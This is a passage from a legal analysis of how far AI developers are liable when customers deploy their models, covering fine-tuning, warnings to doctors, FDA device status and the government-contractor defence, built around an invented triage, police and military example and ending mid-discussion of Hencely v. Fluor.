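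A buyer that ran the test and found the problem has actual knowledge of it, so the developer can argue that the buyer's decision to use the model anyway caused the harm. Developers may therefore want to ask large customers for their test results, which would also help prove that the developers relied on those customers.

#### Models that the buyer has changed

Hacker and Holweg rank the ways customers adapt models, from writing prompts and changing settings, through connecting the model to the customer's documents, to fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Writing a prompt doesn't change the model, so the developer's error rates probably remain a useful guide, but fine-tuning can make them obsolete. If the triage company trains the model on thousands of night photographs, its accuracy on dark images might rise from 70% to 90%. Training only on well-lit photographs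 might lower it to 60%. The developer may have no way of knowing whether accuracy rose or fell.

Several writers would therefore reduce the developer's responsibility as the customer's influence grows. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer should be less liable and the deployer or user more liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would hold each company responsible for the layers of a system that it controls. It adds that recording a customer as the system's owner does not by itself make the customer responsible for layers it can't control. American courts have not yet adopted these proposals for AI.

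Fine-tuning is a good excuse for a developer not knowing about a failure that the extra training introduced, but a weak excuse for hiding one it already knew about. With the developer's file, the triage company would have known what to check before and after the extra training. Hacker and Holweg, who write mainly about European law, similarly argue that a developer is generally not liable for risks that arise only from how a customer uses its model, but can be if it didn't warn about limitations it knew of.

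They also suggest a practical way to trace an error. If the developer keeps a copy of the original model, an expert can give it the photograph of the patient's leg several times. If the original also ranks her as not urgent, the problem probably predates the fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version does, the triage company's fine-tuning may be the cause. The method won't settle every dispute. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company supplies the training data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and notes that each one's share of the harm is hard to prove.

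### Where each defence succeeds

The table applies the California decisions and § 5 to the invented example. It assumes that nobody fine-tuned the model, that the integrators and the army ran no tests on dark images, and that the developer's engineers did no custom work. It leaves out the separate protection for contractors when the government already knew of a danger.

| Customer | Who knew what | "The user already knew" | "We relied on the buyer" | "We sold only a component" |
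|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The developer knew the dark-image error rate and that the tool was for triage. The integrator knew only the 94% figure. The nurse knew that the photographs were dim. | Fails: nurses don't generally know how badly this model reads dim photographs | Fails: the developer gave the integrator no warning and has no evidence of relying on it | Probably fails: the weakness was in the model, and only the developer knew about it |
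| Police force | The developer knew the error rate and that the tool was for identifying suspects. The integrator knew only the 94% figure. The force knew how much of its footage was dark. | Fails: knowing that footage is dark is not knowing how often the model will be wrong | Fails, for the same reasons as in the hospital's case | Probably fails: dark street footage is an ordinary condition for a tool that the developer knew about |
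| Army | The developer knew the error rate but had heard only of "image analysis". The army knew when and where its drones would fly, and had staff who could run tests. | Uncertain: succeeds only if a court decides that the army should have tested for this | Probably fails: the developer would have to prove that it knew the army was, or should have been, aware of this danger, and that it relied on the army to warn its operators | Best chance: an expert buyer did all the integration for a purpose it hadn't disclosed, though a court might still require a warning because the two sides' knowledge was so unequal |

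Much of this would change if the developer had emailed the dark-image results to the buyer before the sale. The army's engineers would then know the error rate, and the developer should win if they used the model at night anyway. In the hospital case, the developer would have a good defence if the integrator had also agreed to show nurses a warning. The developer would still risk liability over the police tool if it knew that the integrator was advertising 94% accuracy to police forces without telling them about the dark-image results.

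## Is it enough to warn the doctor?

The maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, without also warning the patient. This rule, the learned-intermediary doctrine, is more generous to manufacturers than the defence for suppliers that rely on an expert buyer is to those suppliers. If the doctor gets an adequate warning but doesn't pass it on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer. No court appears to have decided whether the doctrine also protects a developer whose model advises doctors.

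### How doctors became the people to warn

The term "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a case the drug maker lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years from November 1958, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The first article on this side effect appeared in October 1959. Sterling Drug added the side effect to Aralen's "product card" the next year, and its sales representatives gave the new card to doctors. But the company didn't write to every doctor until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. The Eighth Circuit upheld an $80,000 judgment for her. Her doctors could have watched for early symptoms, and a jury could reasonably find that the company had warned them too late.

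The court thought the jury could have found that doctors didn't regularly consult the product cards and might miss a change to one. That reasoning is a useful precedent for cases in which a developer discloses a model's weakness only in its system card.

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom gave the reasons courts still cite for the doctrine. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently. The doctor knows both the drug and the patient, weighs the benefits against the dangers, chooses the treatment, and can explain the risk. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban wrote for the California Supreme Court that ordinary patients cannot evaluate highly technical information and might endanger their lives by reacting to it on their own.

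Section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) is a rule based on these reasons. The manufacturer must warn the prescribing doctor and other health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If it knows, or has reason to know, that they won't be in that position, it must warn the patient. For AI, this test is more useful than asking whether a doctor was involved. A doctor who learns that a model misreads dark photographs can take a brighter photograph, but can do much less after learning only that the model is sometimes wrong for reasons nobody can identify.

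The doctrine doesn't excuse a manufacturer that warned nobody. Groban explains that a patient can sue a manufacturer for failing to warn her doctor, but that failure doesn't create a separate duty to warn her directly. The manufacturer doesn't have to warn about risks that are speculative or that the medical profession already knows about. In the triage example, the developer told no one at the hospital about a measured 30% error rate, so the doctrine wouldn't protect it.

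### When the manufacturer must reach the patient

Wyeth also lost *Reyes*. In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of live polio vaccine, with no doctor present. Anita developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, and the nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses didn't pass such warnings on to parents.

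The Fifth Circuit upheld a $200,000 verdict because nobody had made an individual medical judgment about Anita. Wyeth also had reason to know this would happen, since one of its own witnesses testified that the whole industry knew most people received the vaccine at mass vaccinations or county clinics. The court followed *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), in which a man caught polio after a vaccination campaign. LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* says that the jury in *Davis* found for the manufacturer, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. Under these decisions, the manufacturer must either warn vaccine recipients or make sure its buyer does.

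A second exception covers drugs advertised directly to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), women sued over Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the arm. Wyeth had advertised it directly to women. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that markets a drug to patients can't rely entirely on their doctors to warn them. It also presumed that a warning was adequate if it complied with federal rules. Few other courts have adopted this exception.

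West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007). It reasoned that patients now see drug advertisements and have a larger role in choosing their treatment. It also reasoned that manufacturers that profit from those advertisements can warn the people who see them. In 2016 the state legislature reversed the result with a statute that lets manufacturers rely on warnings to health-care providers.

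### A separate warning for the hospital

A manufacturer that has warned the doctor may still have to warn the hospital. Fred Taylor had his prostate removed in 2008 with the da Vinci System, a surgical robot that Intuitive Surgical had sold to Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. The company had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three such operations. His surgeon had done two supervised operations with the robot, and this was his first unsupervised one. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, kidney failure, and nerve and muscle damage, and died about four years later.

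In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, the jury found that Intuitive, which made the surgical robot, had adequately warned the surgeon. Justice Owens (2017), writing for the majority of the Washington Supreme Court, still ordered a new trial because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison. Harrison decided which surgeons could use the robot and how much practice they needed first. It required two supervised operations, while other hospitals in the state required three or four. A hospital has to know the risks to set such rules well. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

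The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a pro-business legal group, objected that the majority hadn't explained how warning the hospital could realistically have helped Taylor. It argued that warning someone else in the supply chain doesn't make a medical device safer, because the doctor is the one who uses it. It also quoted Justice Barbara Madsen, who argued in dissent that a patient can't sue over a duty owed to the hospital.

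The objection about usefulness is weak even on the facts of *Taylor*, because a hospital that knew the risks might have required more practice before letting this surgeon operate alone. It is weaker still for the triage tool, because only the hospital could have refused to buy it or barred its use on the night shift.

*Taylor* has limits as a precedent. The court was interpreting a Washington statute that requires warnings "with the product", and other states may read their own law differently. Also, the manufacturer owes the duty to the purchaser. The hospital bought its tool from the integrator, so the most direct reading would require the integrator to warn the hospital and the developer to warn the integrator.

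### Would the patient have refused?

*Himes* gives some patients another way to prove that a missing warning caused their injury. Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. She says she was warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment caused permanent amnesia and brain damage. Her doctor testified that he would still have recommended the treatment even if he had known about those risks, and the trial court dismissed her case on that ground.

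The California Supreme Court held that Himes could still have a case even if her doctor would have recommended the treatment despite a stronger warning. She would have to show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position, not just Himes herself in hindsight, would then have refused the treatment. The court did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. Boranian, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, complains that plaintiffs are already trying to stretch the ruling "beyond bounds".

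The ruling would help a patient whose surgeon proposes an operation partly because a model recommended it. The surgeon might have told her that the model performs badly on people like her, and she might have asked for a second opinion. The ruling would do little for the triage patient, because nobody asks patients to consent to their place in a queue.

### AI that advises a clinician

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Etkin and Joralemon distinguish AI that advises clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. When a hospital's record system suggests a dose and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it, they think the learned-intermediary doctrine may still protect the developer, because the doctor knows the patient, makes the choice and can explain it. But they note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can fill this role when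 she can't see how the software reached its answer.

In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) thinks the doctrine doesn't fit generative AI at all. The calculations behind a language model's answer don't form a chain of reasoning that a doctor can inspect, and any explanation the model gives is just more output. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. It may present an uncertain answer as a single confident recommendation. Xu therefore argues that the doctor is worse placed than the developer to detect an error.

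Xu illustrates this with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has weak kidneys. A model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets any two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. A busy doctor approves the higher dose, and the patient bleeds severely.

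The example also shows the limits of Xu's argument. The doctor couldn't inspect the model's reasoning, but she could have checked its answer against the drug's label in a minute or two. Doctors also prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works. The doctrine has never required them to understand a product's mechanism, only its risks. So a model's opacity alone doesn't defeat the doctrine if the developer tells doctors how often the model fails and in which conditions they should distrust it.

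Some answers are harder to check. Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied hospitals with a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis.

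Epic had reported better results. A common measure of such models is how often the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. Epic's documentation gave figures of 76% to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. These figures are for an earlier version of the model, which Epic has since revised, but they show how far a model's results in a particular hospital can fall below those its developer reported.

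A doctor who knew about the 12% figure could treat each alert as a reason to look more closely, not as a diagnosis. A warning about the missed cases would be harder for her to use, because when the model misses a patient, no alert appears to prompt her to question it. The hospital could respond better, for example by requiring staff to keep screening patients who had triggered no alert. *Beyond Automation* (2026) similarly describes the doctrine as a useful analogy that fits less well when proper oversight depends on arrangements the individual clinician doesn't control.

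Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) would extend the doctrine instead. It argues that if courts trust doctors because doctors know more about drugs than patients do, courts should trust AI-assisted doctors at least as much, and perhaps AI acting alone. The paper is about drug makers' warnings to doctors. Its argument doesn't help the AI developer, because a doctor can know more about medicine without knowing where the model fails.

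A short warning could be very useful where a model does badly with an identifiable group of patients. Xu reports that one general-purpose model got about 83% of a set of difficult children's cases wrong, a much worse result than those reported for adults. Later models may do better, but a developer with a result like this could easily warn doctors about it, and they could act on the warning because they know which of their patients are children.

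### AI that acts before a clinician sees the case

A triage tool ranks patients by urgency before any doctor has examined them. If it ranks a patient as not urgent, she waits and may be harmed before a doctor sees her. None of the reasons for the learned intermediary doctrine fits this case well, because the doctor doesn't yet know the patient, hasn't chosen to make her wait and has had no chance to explain the risk.

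The developer could answer that § 6(d) also covers "other health-care providers", which would include the nurse. That is fair if the nurse looks at each photograph and decides for herself who should go first. But if she simply calls patients in the order on the screen, her role is close to that of the nurse in *Reyes*, who gave the vaccine to everyone who came.

A hospital's written procedures may not show which of these is happening. Xu describes a hypothetical chatbot that assesses patients' risk of suicide. Clinicians officially supervise it, but the system sends them an assessment only when the risk score is high enough. Over the past year, they have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" results, and almost nobody checks the patients it has wrongly cleared. A developer that can see such figures in its usage data has reason to know that no clinician is exercising individual judgment, just as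 Wyeth had reason to know how clinics gave out its vaccine.

A court that followed *Reyes* would then require the developer to warn the patient or make sure the hospital did. Warning the patient directly would achieve little, because someone in an emergency department with an infected leg may be feverish or unable to read the notice, and she can't choose a different triage system. Going through the hospital makes more sense, since a hospital that had the error rates could tell its nurses to examine anyone whose photograph was dark.

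Etkin and Joralemon describe a pilot scheme in Utah in which an AI platform called Doctronic renews prescriptions for certain drugs that aren't controlled substances, a decision that used to belong to doctors. They leave the scheme's legal consequences aside. But if no doctor reviews a renewal, the developer can't claim that a doctor stood between its model and the patient. The drug's maker might have the same difficulty if it learned of a new danger after the original prescription.

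### AI that advises patients directly

No doctor stands between a consumer chatbot and its user, and Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the reason for protecting the developer therefore disappears. Courts have consistently held that a manufacturer must warn the patient when there is no learned intermediary.

A patient's doctor didn't choose the chatbot, has received no warning about it and may not know that the patient used it. This is true even if, as a developer might reply, the chatbot tells people to see a doctor. In an American Medical Association survey that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 29% of nearly 1,700 doctors said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

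Many people act on the advice. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of what they read. Etkin and Joralemon also describe a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely combine Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with verapamil, a heart drug. It answered that there was no interaction, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Nearly three-quarters of its answers in that study were incomplete or wrong. The study dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how unfit a popular product could be for a task people were already using it for.

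Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), writing in Nature Medicine, tested a more recent tool, ChatGPT Health. The tool, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets people connect their medical records and ask about symptoms. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days, or of lungs close to failing, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms.

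A warning of unfitness should contain a figure like this 52%, even though real patients can add details that a written case leaves out and OpenAI has released newer models since. Lanphear, a defence lawyer who discusses the study without naming the tool, says its developer describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". She expects plaintiffs to argue that this disclaimer is inadequate because the product's design invites people to use it for those purposes. A person with chest pain would learn more from "In tests, this tool failed to send people to hospital in about half of emergencies. Do not use it to decide whether to go."

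Etkin and Joralemon think doctors face a more immediate problem than developers do. If patients foreseeably act on a chatbot's advice, a careful doctor may have to ask about it, and one who doesn't could be liable for malpractice. They suggest that doctors ask a single question about AI when taking a patient's history. Doctors already have to ask about every medicine and supplement a patient takes, but this question would also reveal drugs the patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice. The duty to ask would come from malpractice law, not from the learned-intermediary doctrine, and a doctor's failure to ask wouldn't excuse a developer that had hidden a known danger.

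### When the FDA treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the law's definition of a device includes some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts part of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, explain the two main limits on the exemption:

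- Software that analyses a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic device, is still a device.
- Other software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt only if its developer intends them to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption covers only software that advises health professionals, so a tool that tells patients how to treat a disease doesn't qualify. The hospital's triage tool is probably a device because it analyses photographs of wounds for a medical purpose.

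In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. Under the 2022 version, a tool that gave the clinician only one recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions for the exemption. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. Xu argues that generative models fail that condition, for the same reasons that make the learned-intermediary doctrine a bad fit.

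A developer therefore has two reasons to claim that clinicians can check its model's recommendations. If they can, its software may avoid FDA review, and a court is more likely to accept the doctor as a learned intermediary. Evans and Pasquale suggest how a patient could use that claim against the developer. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The patient's lawyer could ask the doctor at trial to explain how the software reached its recommendation. If she couldn't, the software would have departed from the design the developer described.

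Evans and Pasquale also argue that FDA regulation makes it much easier to treat software as a product. The FDA regulates medical products, while the states regulate medical services, so when the agency classifies software as a device, it also decides that the software isn't a service. They expect state courts to accept that decision, partly because judges usually defer to the agency's scientific judgments.

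That goes a little too far, because a state court can accept that software is a device under federal regulation and still decide for itself what counts as a product under its own tort law. And in *Loper Bright* (2024), which came after their chapter, the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. Even so, FDA clearance would give the triage patient a better argument than the chatbot plaintiffs have, since it would be odd for a company to obtain federal clearance for a medical device and then tell a jury that it sells only information.

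The argument is less useful against the developer of a general-purpose model, because device status depends on the intended use and the integrator offers the tool for triage. The patient could argue that the model is part of a device, since the definition of a device includes components. That argument would be strongest if the developer had marketed its model to makers of medical software.

### When federal approval blocks the claim

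Device status can also help the defendant. The federal statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict that a company should have given a stronger warning can count as such a requirement. If it does, federal law preempts, or displaces, the patient's claim. The result depends largely on how the FDA let the device onto the market.

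*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Riegel's claims over the catheter's design and label. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through the easier 510(k) process, in which the FDA checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

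| Route to market | What the FDA reviews | Effect on a failure-to-warn claim |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence that a high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective | Usually preempted under *Riegel*, unless the company broke a federal requirement that matches the state-law duty |
| 510(k) clearance | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | Usually allowed under *Lohr* |
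| De Novo classification | Whether a new type of device with low or moderate risk can be reasonably safe and effective under the FDA's controls | Undecided by the Supreme Court |
| Exempt software | Nothing | Not preempted by this provision, which covers only devices |

The FDA has cleared nearly all medical AI devices through the 510(k) process, and by 2024 it had granted premarket approval to only three. This puts most developers and integrators of medical AI in an awkward position, because clearance makes their software look like a product but doesn't protect them from failure-to-warn claims.

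A patient should also avoid basing her case on a claim that the company misled the FDA. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), people who blamed bone screws for their injuries alleged that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because punishing fraud against the FDA is the agency's own responsibility. Lanphear reads the decision to mean that private plaintiffs also can't sue a company merely for failing to submit its software for review, though she thinks such a failure could still influence a jury. The triage patient should therefore argue that state law required the developer to disclose the dark-image result to the integrator or the hospital, rather than that the developer hid the file from the FDA. The state-law duty would exist even if the FDA had never looked at the tool.

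## Does selling to the United States government remove liability?

Of the three customers in the invented example, only the army belongs to the federal government. Suppose that on a night flight the army's system labels a family's van as a military vehicle, and a strike kills the driver. Her relatives probably can't sue the army. The United States has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only where Congress has agreed. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits for many injuries, but not for claims arising from officials' policy choices (the "discretionary function" exception) or from combat in wartime (the "combatant activities" exception). The relatives would therefore seek compensation from the developer.

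Selling a model to the government doesn't give the developer the government's immunity. The developer may still have the government-contractor defence, which blocks a state tort claim when the government made the choice the plaintiff is challenging and the contractor had told the government about the dangers it knew of. The defence wouldn't ordinarily help with the triage tool or the police tool, because a private hospital and a city police force are not part of the federal government.

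### *Boyle v. United Technologies*

The government contractor defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach during a training exercise in April 1983, but couldn't get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure holds an outward-opening hatch shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but the Fourth Circuit reversed.

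Justice Scalia, writing for a 5–4 majority, based Sikorsky's protection on the federal government's interest in buying equipment on its own terms, not on a statute. If a state could hold Sikorsky liable for a hatch design the government had chosen, the company would either refuse to build it or raise its price. The higher price would make the government pay for a decision that nobody could sue it over. Choosing a military design often means trading some safety for combat effectiveness, and Scalia didn't want juries to second-guess that choice.

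A federal interest wasn't enough by itself, however. State law gives way only when it significantly conflicts with that interest, and Scalia compared several purchases to show when it does:

- **An air conditioner.** The government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract, so there is no conflict.
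- **Helicopters from stock.** An official orders them by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature.
- **A helicopter built to approved drawings.** The drawings show a hatch that opens outwards. State law would require the opposite of what the contract requires.

The Court then held that a state can't impose liability for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions all hold:

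1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The specifications and the conforming equipment show that an official considered the feature, not just the contractor. Scalia also made immunity depend on the contractor disclosing the risks it knows about. Otherwise a manufacturer would have a reason to hide them, since disclosure might lose it the contract and silence would carry no penalty. The developer in the example never showed the army its dark-image file, so it would lose the defence on that ground alone, unless the army already knew about the problem.

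The condition covers only dangers "known to the supplier". Scalia rejected a rival test partly because a contractor that helped with the design would be at risk of liability unless it identified every defect. *Boyle* thus gives a developer a reason to report the dangers it has found, but no reason to look for them. A developer could argue that one engineer's trial on 200 pictures never amounted to knowledge. That argument would be harder to make under § 388, which also covers dangers that a supplier has "reason to know" about.

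Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that a company could get immunity through "a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He added that Congress had resisted contractors' long campaign for such a defence. A jury must decide whether a contractor has met the conditions, unless the evidence could support only one answer. The majority sent the case back instead of ruling for Sikorsky because the Fourth Circuit hadn't made clear whether it had found only one possible answer or had decided the question itself.

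### When the claim is about a missing warning

Boyle's father challenged a design. A plaintiff who sues over a missing warning can accept that the contractor built exactly what the government ordered and still argue that the contractor should have warned people about the danger.

The Second Circuit's *In re Joint Eastern and Southern District New York Asbestos Litigation* (1990), often called *Grispo* after one of the workers, concerned asbestos cement that Eagle-Picher supplied for ships at the Brooklyn Navy Yard around the Second World War. The Navy required asbestos because the cement had to withstand temperatures above 500 degrees Fahrenheit. A typical Navy rule required labels to give the material's name, quantity and weight, but didn't mention hazards.

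The Second Circuit held that a contractor can use the government contractor defence against a failure-to-warn claim only if the government "dictated" the content of the warnings. It summed up the defence as "The Government made me do it." An order to use asbestos doesn't conflict with a duty to warn people about it. Eagle-Picher had evidence that the Navy hid the danger from shipyard workers for fear of lawsuits and labour trouble. The court answered that the Navy's failure to warn the workers hadn't prevented Eagle-Picher from warning them. It sent the case back for the trial judge to check whether other Navy labelling rules had prevented Eagle-Picher from giving a warning.

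Eagle-Picher also argued that a contractor that must warn the government under *Boyle* need not warn anyone else. The court disagreed, because warning the government lets officials decide what to buy with full knowledge of the risks, while warning users helps them protect themselves. A developer that tells the army its system's error rates has therefore met one condition of the defence, but it may still owe a warning to the soldiers who operate the system.

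Judge Roger Miner, concurring, thought the Navy would have specified a warning if it had wanted one, so its failure to specify one was a protected choice. Under that reasoning, an official who never thought about warnings counts as having decided against them. The majority's rule fits *Boyle* better, because Scalia wanted to protect decisions that officials had actually made.

The Sixth Circuit asks for less involvement by the government. In July 1990 an Army Chinook helicopter was carrying a 15,760-pound concrete block on a night training flight at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The block lodged in a hillside, the pilot couldn't release it, and the crash killed three of the five crew. In the Sixth Circuit's *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995), the court held that Boeing had a defence to the claim that the cargo hooks were badly designed, but that this didn't dispose of the warning claim. For warnings,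 a contractor must show that:

1. federal officials used their own judgment in approving whatever warnings there were;
2. the warnings that the contractor gave matched the approved ones;
3. the contractor told the United States about dangers that it knew of and the United States did not.

Under this version the contractor can write the warnings itself, provided that officials review their substance.

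Boeing won when *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* returned to the Sixth Circuit in 1998. The Army had reviewed the operator's manual at least nine times before Boeing delivered it, and its staff had gone through it page by page. The manual warned that the hooks might not open if the sling was slack. The plaintiffs argued that the Army had never considered a warning about a different danger, that a dragging load could catch the sling on an open hook. The court held that the reviewers didn't have to discuss each hazard, because they understood the proposed warnings well enough to recognise what was missing and were willing to have it fixed.

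The 1998 decision also addressed what counts as warning the government. Boeing had given the Army a "Hazard Analysis", a list of possible malfunctions with their causes, effects and any precautions. In it, Boeing described how a dragging load could fail to come off the hook, classed the result as "catastrophic", and reported that the failure was unlikely but nobody could eliminate the risk. The plaintiffs objected that this document went only to design engineers, not to pilots or the people who wrote the manual. The court replied that a contractor must warn "the United States" in a reasonably effective way, but need not warn particular people within it.

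Contractors have continued to win such cases. A federal court in Tennessee dismissed warning claims over the crash of an AH-6M helicopter south of Baghdad, according to Mondaq's *District Court Holds Contractor Not Liable for Army Helicopter Pilot's Paralysis*.

An AI developer could meet the Sixth Circuit's test more easily, because it could draft a notice about dark images and ask the army to review it. Under the Second Circuit's test, the developer would have to show that the army had decided what the drone operators would read. The army might well have done so, since its own engineers built the system and presumably wrote the instructions. Neither test would help a developer that hid the figures from the people writing the instructions.

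### Ordinary commercial goods

*In re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* (9th Cir. 1992) involved sailors and shipyard workers with asbestos diseases who sued the makers of Navy insulation. The court held that *Boyle* protects only suppliers of military equipment, and that goods readily available to commercial buyers in much the same form don't qualify. An Owens-Illinois executive had testified that the company sold "very, very, little" of its insulation to the Navy compared with its private sales. The court reasoned that a company that sells mostly to private buyers has already included the cost of ordinary liability in its prices, so liability to one more customer is unlikely to change what it charges or sells.

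The Ninth Circuit added that the defence would have failed against the warning claims even if insulation were military equipment, because the companies had conceded that the Navy never forbade them to put warnings on it.

A developer that sells the army the same model it sells to banks is in much the same position as Owens-Illinois. Not every judge has drawn the line there, however. Brennan complained that *Boyle* would cover any made-to-order item the government bought, even the Postal Service's mail cars, and the Third Circuit later let an ambulance maker raise the defence in *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993). In his concurrence in *Grispo*, Miner pointed out that Agent Orange, the defoliant used in Vietnam, was made of stock chemicals that the government had ordered companies to combine in a particular way. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model might become military equipment if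 the army specified how to retrain it. But if the model already misread dark images, and the army's specifications didn't address that weakness, the weakness would still be a stock feature.

Making a product for soldiers isn't enough to remove liability either. Hundreds of thousands of veterans blamed hearing damage on the Combat Arms earplug, which Aearo Technologies began selling to the Army in the late 1990s. 3M, which bought Aearo in 2008, said the earplug came from close collaboration with the military. In the Northern District of Florida's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, Judge M. Casey Rodgers rejected 3M's government contractor defence in July 2020 for lack of evidence. The Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit* quotes her as writing that the earplug's design "came into existence without any input from the Army", which had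 never asked companies to propose one. Seeger Weiss, a law firm for the plaintiffs, also quotes her finding of no evidence that the Army had approved specifications.

Mondaq's *Federal Court Says I Can't Hear You to 3M Company's Efforts* concludes that a manufacturer without a design contract has no immunity. A developer that creates a "defence edition" of its model on its own initiative, and then offers it to the Pentagon, would therefore have trouble with the first condition. (3M had separately settled the government's own fraud claim over the earplugs in 2018.)

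A contractor's legal position can improve if the government buys its product again after learning of a defect. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), the government had bought replacement parts knowing of a design defect. The Second Circuit held that such a purchase could take the place of approving specifications, because the government had chosen the product with its flaw. If the army learned about the dark images and renewed its contract anyway, the developer might have a defence for strikes after the renewal, but not for earlier ones.

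### Deaths in combat: *Koohi* and *Saleh*

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The ship used Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and directs weapons against them. Relatives sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis, alleging that the system was defective.

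In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. It held that the United States was immune under the combatant-activities exception, which applied even though Congress had not declared war, and that federal law preempted the claims against the companies. In its view, the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force in combat, and allowing suits against weapon makers would create that duty. These rules applied even though the passengers were civilians and the Navy had shot down their plane by mistake.

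*Koohi* is the closest precedent for a suit over AI targeting, but its facts are an imperfect match. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The relatives might therefore have lost on causation even without the immunity.

The D.C. Circuit extended the idea from equipment to services in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009). Iraqis who alleged they were abused at Abu Ghraib and other prisons sued two companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators. The court held that federal law preempts tort claims against a contractor when the military has integrated it into combatant activities and retains command authority over it. The rule applied whether or not the military had authorised the conduct. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* doesn't protect a contractor that violates federal policy.

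### *Hencely v. Fluor*

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court largely adopted Garland's view. Fluor was a contractor at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The military's "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military vetted Ahmad Nayeb, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A Fluor subcontractor hired him to work in the base's vehicle yard.

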